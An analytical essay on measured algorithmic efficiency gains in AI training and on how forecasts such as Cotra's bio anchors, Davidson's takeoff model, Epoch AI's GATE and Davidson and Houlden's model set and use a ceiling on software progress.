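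Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this directly. They took one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public collection of text, from each year from 2019 to 2025. They combined recipes and collections from different years to train models, using up to 1e19 FLOP, and compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a new recipe usually helped about as much with old data as with new.

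Together, they improved efficiency about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is far below Epoch AI's best guess, but the experiment left out post-training, companies' unpublished methods and any gains that appear only in larger runs. Data may also account for a smaller share of the gains in larger models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can learn from almost anything useful. They also think the main value of new model designs was to make very large training runs possible, which a comparison at 1e19 FLOP can't measure.

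If data is the main source of progress, improvement could slow even though better learning algorithms remain undiscovered, because there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed collection of text. Models can write more text, but Patel and Han did not test how much that helps.

### Gains that grow with scale

Besides comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* removed modern features from a small Transformer, one or several at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most features saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from the LSTM, predicted a total saving of a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9. Improvements often overlap, which is another reason for caution about Davidson and Houlden's estimate, which multiplies seven factors.

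The gain from Chinchilla's rebalancing grew with computation, as did the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The revised version of the paper breaks down the total gain over the LSTM at 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times |
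| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Over 11 years, the gain averages about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The largest LSTM in the experiments had only about 20 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have come closer to the Transformer.

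Measured progress can therefore continue after new ideas stop, so a rising trend relative to an old method is weak evidence that researchers are still finding better ones. If a laboratory trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with about four times as much computation as the year before, its efficiency relative to the LSTM would rise by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. There would be no measured progress relative to an ordinary Transformer, because the model would remain about twice as efficient.

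Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that companies avoid most of this problem because they probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 1e25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3e25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should also train a model with the new methods and only 1e25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match that model, the gain without extra computation is 2.5-fold.

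Davidson's argument is plausible, but only the companies have the data to test it. The modest size of recent Claude training runs gives it some support, since larger runs can't explain much of Claude's improvement.

### A race to a fixed target

The NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, avoids some of these problems because the target never changes. Contestants train a small language model on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about 3 minutes in January 2025. It hardly improved over the next seven months, reaching about 2.8 minutes in August, then fell to around 2 minutes by the end of the year.

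The gains shrank from about 1.2 orders of magnitude in the first eight months to less than 0.2 in the rest of 2025. Part of the early improvement came from adding known techniques to an old recipe, so not all of the drop is evidence of an approaching limit. The seven months of slow progress also did not mean that contestants had run out of ideas. But the time can't keep falling forever, because the target is fixed.

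The race is a poor guide to how much better large models could become. It measures time, so contestants can also improve their times with faster code that does the same arithmetic. And a method that helps only in training runs a million times larger would never set a record.

### Can researchers test new ideas without more computation?

Finding better algorithms takes computation as well as ideas. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that software could improve by more than about one order of magnitude unless the computation available for experiments also grows. They worry that researchers and experiments are complements, so adding more of one helps less and less without more of the other. For example, if experiments take up half of a research project's time, even infinitely fast researchers would only double its speed.

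The idea that hardware limits the discovery of algorithms predates language models. Overcoming Bias' *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that there may always be plenty of decent algorithmic ideas, most of which are hard to explore with the computers available. This could explain why algorithms and hardware have often improved at similar rates.

The limit is more serious if experiments have to be large. A laboratory with 1e21 FLOP per second has about 3e28 FLOP a year. If it used all of this for experiments, it could run 3 million tests of 1e22 FLOP each, but only about 300 of 1e26 or three of 1e28. Small tests are enough for an improvement that works equally well at every scale. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Epoch AI adds that ideas can also fail at small scale and work at large scale, since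 training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time.

One reply is that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a laboratory can train ten times as many models of a given capability with the same computation. This helps with testing ideas on models as good as today's, but not if each new idea has to work in the largest run the laboratory can carry out. Another reply is that some improvements may not need large tests. Epoch AI mentions better reinforcement learning environments and the possibility of many small gains that don't depend on scale. It still expects the shortage of computation to be a strong constraint, partly because researchers would probably have found the easy gains already.

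METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but outsiders can't assess this well. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's observation also doesn't test Erdil and Barnett's claim, which is about progress with a fixed amount of computation for experiments. A proper test would need a laboratory to hold that amount fixed for several years while adding researchers or AI systems that do their work. There is no public record of anyone doing this, so a limit of one order of magnitude remains a guess.

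### Would a slowdown be visible in time?

Current measurements are too imprecise to reveal a ceiling in advance, even if progress slows gradually as it nears that ceiling. Suppose efficiency now improves sixfold a year, the ceiling is 4 orders of magnitude away, and the yearly gain in orders of magnitude shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance.

| Years from now | Distance left | Yearly factor |
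|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 OOMs | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 OOMs | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 OOMs | 2.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 OOMs | 2.0 |

After three years, almost half of the distance to the ceiling would be covered, and the yearly factor would be 2.7. That is still within the 2-to-50 range that Ho, Denain and colleagues give for progress today. If the ceiling were 10 orders of magnitude away instead, the yearly factor after three years would be 4.1, and researchers could not reliably tell the two cases apart with current methods.

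AI companies could measure algorithmic progress more precisely by regularly training models with old and new methods at several sizes. A measured slowdown could still have causes other than a nearby limit, such as a shortage of data or of computation for experiments, and a new design could end it.

Progress also doesn't have to slow before it stops. For the problem of finding the largest total in a list, the last improvement cut the number of steps from n log n to n, which is the limit. If learning algorithms kept improving sixfold a year until they reached a ceiling 4 orders of magnitude away, they would reach it in about five years, and the trend would show no slowdown before then.

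## How do AI forecasts build in a ceiling?

A forecast that runs to 2050 or 2100 has to assume how far algorithmic efficiency can rise. Some growth models predict infinite efficiency within a finite time unless the modeller adds a limit. Forecasters therefore pick a maximum, although nobody has measured one, and decide how progress slows as efficiency approaches it.

Four models show the main ways to build in a ceiling. Cotra's 2020 forecast gives each of its biological anchors a separate cap. Tom Davidson extended her approach in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy on AI takeoff, the period from when AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work to when it could do all of it. *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth, which then fund more investment. Davidson and Houlden's 2025 paper for Forethought starts later, once AI can do all AI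 research.

| Model | Maximum improvement | Source of the number | How progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2 to 5 OOMs from 2020 | Judgment, different for each anchor | Slow doubling, limited by a cap |
| Davidson (2023) | about 12 OOMs from 2020 | Human lifetime learning | Diminishing returns to research |
| GATE | 5 OOMs from 2025 (range 1.7 to 8) | Three rough arguments | Growth shrinks with the distance left |
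| Davidson and Houlden | 6 to 16 OOMs after AI automates AI research | Human learning, plus guessed improvements on it | Returns to research fall steadily to zero |

### Cotra's caps

Two of Cotra's six anchors count operations directly, one in a single human lifetime and the other in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. The other four start from the brain's speed and use scaling laws to estimate how much training a model of that speed would need. The genome anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, while the three neural network anchors give it as many as an ordinary network of that speed would have.

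The neural network anchors differ in horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has helped. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* puts the short horizon at one second to about 17 minutes, the medium at up to 12 days, and the long at up to 32 years.

| Anchor | Cap on improvement from 2020 | Time for efficiency to double | Lowest median requirement by 2100 | Yearly gain that would reach the cap in six years |
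|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2 OOMs | 3.5 years | 1e26 FLOP | 2.2 times |
| Short horizon | 2 OOMs | 3 years | 3e29 FLOP | 2.2 times |
| Genome | 3 OOMs | 3 years | 3e30 FLOP | 3.2 times |
| Medium horizon | 3 OOMs | 2 years | 3e31 FLOP | 3.2 times |
| Long horizon | 4 OOMs | 2 years | 1e34 FLOP | 4.6 times |
| Evolution | 5 OOMs | 2 years | 1e36 FLOP | 6.8 times |

The last column is calculated from the caps. The anchors that require the most compute have the most room for improvement, which makes sense because a process as inefficient as evolution should leave more to improve.

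But even the highest cap looks low next to some of Cotra's evidence. Her data on the rate of progress included software for a standard set of optimisation problems. On the same hardware, the time it took to solve them halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. That adds up to 5.8 OOMs in 21 years, more than she allowed for any anchor over 80 years. She gave reasons to expect slower progress towards transformative AI. For example, researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure how much computation it takes to train a transformative model.

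### Has progress already exceeded the caps?

Six years of threefold yearly gains would total 2.9 OOMs, which exceeds the caps for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and almost reaches the next two. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, the total would be 4.7 OOMs, above every cap except evolution's. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of yearly gains from 3-fold to 60-fold, and the top of that range would give more than 10 OOMs. But the 1.9-fold rate from Patel and Han's experiment would give only 1.7 OOMs, which is below every cap.

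The caps start from the methods of 2020, so some measured progress doesn't count towards them. For example, most of the gain that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which researchers already had in 2020. The other improvements, some of which also predate 2020, multiply to a gain of about 9.6 times by 2023, or about one order of magnitude. That figure excludes gains from better data and post-training.

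Even so, the 2-OOM caps are probably too low. Exceeding them by 2026 required only a 2.2-fold gain each year, and even Patel and Han's rate, which excludes post-training, comes close to that. It is less clear whether the 3-OOM caps are too low, and we can't tell from the evidence whether progress has exceeded the higher ones.

All of these rates come from ordinary benchmarks, but Cotra's caps apply to training a transformative model. A more direct test would be to build one. If training it took 1e25 FLOP, that would be below the lowest median requirement for every anchor. Companies can already do training runs of that size, since Google's language model Gemini Ultra took about 5e25 FLOP, according to *GATE*.

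Even that result might not show that the caps were wrong, because 2020 methods could have needed less compute than the median estimate. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that her estimate of that compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude, a much wider range than the caps of 2 to 5 orders of magnitude.

### Faster progress makes a cap matter more

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from early 2026, attributes Cotra's overly late forecast mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that efficiency would improve about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 3.0-fold. Her main source measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, an easy target by 2020, and efficiency improves faster on harder tasks. She also lengthened the doubling times in her sources, which were 13 to 16 months, to at least two years. She acknowledged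 in her report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

Cotra's forecast had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. She also made smaller errors about spending and chips. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's, predicts AGI (AI that can do essentially all cognitive work) in 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's numbers. The review adds that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close.

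That is true only if the correction also raises her caps. If algorithms improve threefold each year, an anchor capped at 2 OOMs reaches its limit in 2024, one capped at 3 OOMs in 2026, and one capped at 4 OOMs in 2028. After that, only cheaper chips and higher spending could bring transformative AI closer. Davidson's model avoids this problem because its ceiling is about 12 OOMs.

At Cotra's slower rates, the caps mattered much less. The medium-horizon anchor would reach its cap of 3 orders of magnitude around 2040, whereas without the cap it would have gained 4.5 by 2050. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that spending would double every two years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. Together, these trends would make up the missing 1.5 orders of magnitude in five or six years.

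A delay of that size hardly changes a forecast of around mid-century. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that modest changes to the parameters can move the result by decades. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because algorithms had improved faster than she expected.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, criticised the forecast for treating algorithmic efficiency as a single fixed path. Testing a range of rates and caps would have shown how strongly the two interact.

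### GATE's gradual slowdown

*GATE* makes progress slow down smoothly. Let S be software efficiency, which is 1 at the start of 2025, and let S_max be its ceiling. The growth rate of S is

g × (log S_max − log S)/(log S_max − log S₀).

Here g is the growth rate without a ceiling, and S₀ is the starting value of S. The fraction is the share of the original distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). The default ceiling is 10^5. When S reaches 10^2.5, or about 316, half of the 5 OOMs remain, so the growth rate is half of g. At S = 10^4, it is a fifth of g. Efficiency approaches the ceiling but never reaches it.

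The growth rate g also changes. In *GATE* it is proportional to

S^(−0.32) × (research spending)^0.14.

The first factor reflects ideas getting harder to find as software improves. The table shows this factor's effect separately from the ceiling's, with research spending held constant.

| Efficiency (S) | Growth left after the ceiling's effect | Growth left after ideas get harder to find | Both together |
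|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 80% | 48% | 38% |
| 316 | 50% | 16% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 5% | 1% |

With constant spending, the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows progress much more than the ceiling does. Higher spending only partly makes up for this. GATE starts with $5 billion a year for software research, and raising that a thousandfold, to $5 trillion, would multiply growth by only 2.6. At that spending level and S = 316, efficiency would double every 4.7 years, or every 2.4 years without the ceiling, compared with every year at the start.

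### Where GATE's ceiling comes from

*GATE* calls its default ceiling highly speculative and gives three arguments for it. One starts from Bubeck and Sellke's theorem that fitting n examples of d-dimensional data with a smooth function takes at least n × d parameters. For the ImageNet photographs, *GATE* sets n to 1,000, the number of categories, and d to 40, an estimate of the images' intrinsic dimension, which gives 40,000 parameters. It also assumes 400 tokens per category, or 400,000 in total. By the 6ND rule, training would then take about 1e11 FLOP. The best model *GATE* considers took 4e21 FLOP to train, which suggests room for more than 10 orders of magnitude of improvement.

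This calculation is too optimistic, because n in the theorem is the number of training examples. Setting it to 1,000 assumes that one photograph is enough to learn each category. With a million photographs, the same steps give 40 million parameters, 400 million tokens and about 1e17 FLOP. The room for improvement shrinks to 4.6 OOMs, close to GATE's default. Even 4.6 OOMs may be too high, since the theorem gives only the minimum number of parameters for a smooth fit, and finding the right values could take far more than 6ND FLOP.

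GATE's argument from the brain follows Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson's median estimate for training AGI with 2020 methods was 1e36 FLOP, 12 OOMs more than the 1e24 FLOP a human brain uses in a lifetime. The other argument is that efficiency had improved by about 4 OOMs since 2014, so another 4 seemed more likely than not.

The default of 5 orders of magnitude is far below the first two estimates and slightly above the third. *GATE* lets users choose any ceiling from 50 times the 2025 level to 100 million times. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, it will reach the lowest of these ceilings by early 2027.

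Forecasters can set a firmer limit for hardware than for learning algorithms, because they have no physical law for algorithms comparable to those that constrain hardware. GATE caps the world's total computation based on the energy efficiency of chips and the heat the Earth can give off. A Forethought essay estimates that chips now do about 1e13 FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude below the physical limit for conventional computing. Both estimates still depend on engineering assumptions.

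### The ceiling and the size of the training run

In *GATE*, AI can do every task in the economy once its training reaches about 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute. Under the default settings, using more compute to run the trained model can make up for at most 2.5 orders of magnitude of this. This ceiling means that physical computation and better software must still bring the training run to at least about 10^34 FLOP of effective compute.

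| Ceiling on software, relative to 2025 | Smallest physical training run for full automation |
|---|---|
| 50 times | 2e32 FLOP |
| 100,000 times (default) | 1e29 FLOP |
| 100 million times | 1e26 FLOP |

Companies could carry out the smallest of these runs today, but the largest is about a million times too large for them. The choice of ceiling is therefore one of the most important in GATE for judging whether full automation is affordable at all. The requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP is even less certain, ranging from 10^33 to 10^41. GATE took it from Cotra's estimate for 2020 methods but measures software progress from 2025, so the default may be too high by the amount software improved in those five years.

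### Returns that fall to zero

Davidson and Houlden make the returns to research fall as software approaches its ceiling. They measure these returns with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In their model AI does the research, so better software also provides more research labour. Each doubling of software therefore takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

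In the model, r falls by the same amount after every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. The median starting value of r is 1.2. It falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and progress slows from then on. If the ceiling is 11 OOMs away, the middle of the assumed range, r reaches 1 after only 1.8 OOMs, with 9.2 OOMs of possible improvement left.

The speed-up before that point is small. Each doubling takes

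2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the previous one, where p measures how much extra researchers help when they work at the same time. Its median value is 0.3. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. At r = 0.6, halfway to the ceiling, each takes 15% more.

The table applies this rule to different starting values and distances. It shows the fastest pace progress reaches, as a multiple of its pace when AI first takes over the research.

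| Starting r | Share of the distance before progress slows | Peak pace, ceiling 6 OOMs away | 11 OOMs away | 16 OOMs away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.4 | 58% | 2.6 times | 5.6 times | 12 times |
| 3.6 | 72% | 4.9 times | 17 times | 62 times |

These figures count a doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of software. Davidson and Houlden count it as about two, because more capable AI is worth more than extra copies of the same AI. Their method would raise every figure in the table without changing the pattern. Moving the ceiling by 10 OOMs barely changes the peak pace at the median r, but changes it more than tenfold at 3.6, the highest r in their range.

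The shape of the decline can matter more than the position of the ceiling. If r stayed at 1.2 until software was within 1 OOM of a ceiling that started 11 OOMs away, the pace would peak at 3.2 times its starting level, compared with 1.1 times under the steady decline. Davidson and Houlden say that their rule could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software is very close to the limit, or they might fall sharply far from it, for example if further gains require experiments that need more computation than anyone has.

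The assumed ceiling also affects the starting value of r. Davidson and Houlden begin with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They raise it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, and raise it again for post-training. They then lower it to 1.7 because computation stays fixed in their scenario. Finally, they assume a ceiling about 10 OOMs away and 3 OOMs of progress by 2030, which lowers r to 1.2. If the ceiling were 5 OOMs away, the same step would lower r to about 0.7, and progress would never accelerate. If it were 20 OOMs away, r would be about 1.4.

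### Near and far ceilings in the simulations

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for the ceiling, r, p and the initial speed-up from automation. They measure progress in years at the recent rate, counting a tenfold gain (1 OOM) as one year because effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. At least three years of progress happened within one year in 57% of the simulations, and at least ten years of progress in 18%.

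The ceiling is always at least 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) away, which leaves room for three years of progress. Whether that progress happens within one year depends on the initial speed-up and the returns to research. But ten years of progress is impossible when the ceiling is less than 10 OOMs away, as it is in 40% of the simulations. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a ceiling about 30 OOMs away, unless a new kind of AI made effective compute a poor measure of progress.

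In a variant that begins before AI has fully taken over research, the ceiling is 9 to 19 orders of magnitude away and the median r is 1.7. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, partly because the ceiling now rules this out in only 10% of cases and partly because r is higher. The published results don't separate the two effects.

Progress could also hit a limit on speed well before any limit on efficiency. In a July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection, Phil Trammell argues that models of this kind leave out an important parameter. Even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well their work can be divided, coordinated and recombined. Davidson and Houlden's model partly allows for this, since thirty times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times as fast. Trammell's argument suggests that this penalty might change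 as the number of researchers grows.

### Models in which the ceiling is far away

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy mostly covers progress that ends well below the model's ceiling. He estimates that AGI needs about 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. Better software, cheaper chips and higher spending all help close this gap. Even if software alone closed a 4-OOM gap, it would use only a third of the 12 OOMs available.

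Other assumptions therefore determine how long takeoff lasts. In a simple calculation that ignores automation, effective compute grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and takeoff lasts eight years. The full model adds bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff to 12 years. It then adds AI's own contribution to research, which shortens takeoff to five years. The median over many simulations is about three years.

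The ceiling matters more to Davidson's forecast for the period after AGI. He guesses that AI would go from AGI to far beyond human ability in less than a year, mainly because AGI would increase software research more than tenfold. That requires room for software to improve. In 2023 he thought software was doubling about once a year. At that rate it would gain about 7 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2043, his median year for AGI, leaving 5 before it reached his ceiling, or none if the ceiling were as low as Cotra's.

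The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, also includes limits on how capable AI can become. Its developers say these limits slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on how long AI takes to reach superintelligence. This may be partly because they define a superintelligent AI as one that is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and a typical professional. If the limits are far above that level, AI will pass that level before the limits slow progress much.

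The forecast is much more sensitive to how fast AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. If the limits are ignored, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling of research speed faster than the last in 38% of simulations, but in the median case each doubling would take 20% longer than the last.

### When does the ceiling decide the answer?

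The ceiling has little influence on a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone well below it. A low ceiling can matter, as it does in Cotra's model when efficiency improves threefold a year. The rate of progress and the returns to research matter more, and forecasters can at least compare those with data. The way progress slows toward the ceiling also matters, but evidence about it is scarce because nobody has watched a field of machine learning approach a known ceiling.

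The ceiling alone can determine whether something will ever be possible. *The Closing Window* warns that governments could not control dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters if a single consumer chip were enough to train it. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 1e26 FLOP today. By *GATE*'s figures, one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that costs about $30,000, can do roughly 3e22 FLOP in a year. Training the model on one such chip within a year would require an efficiency gain of about 3.5 orders of magnitude.

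If efficiency could rise by only another two orders of magnitude, this would never happen. With GATE's default of five orders of magnitude it could, and at a steady sixfold gain each year it would take about four and a half years. But the relevant ceiling is on how far the computation needed for a fixed level of capability can be reduced, and that may be much lower than the ceiling on what a fixed amount of computation can achieve. GATE uses one number for both, and acknowledges that this simplification ignores how improvements vary with the scale of computation.
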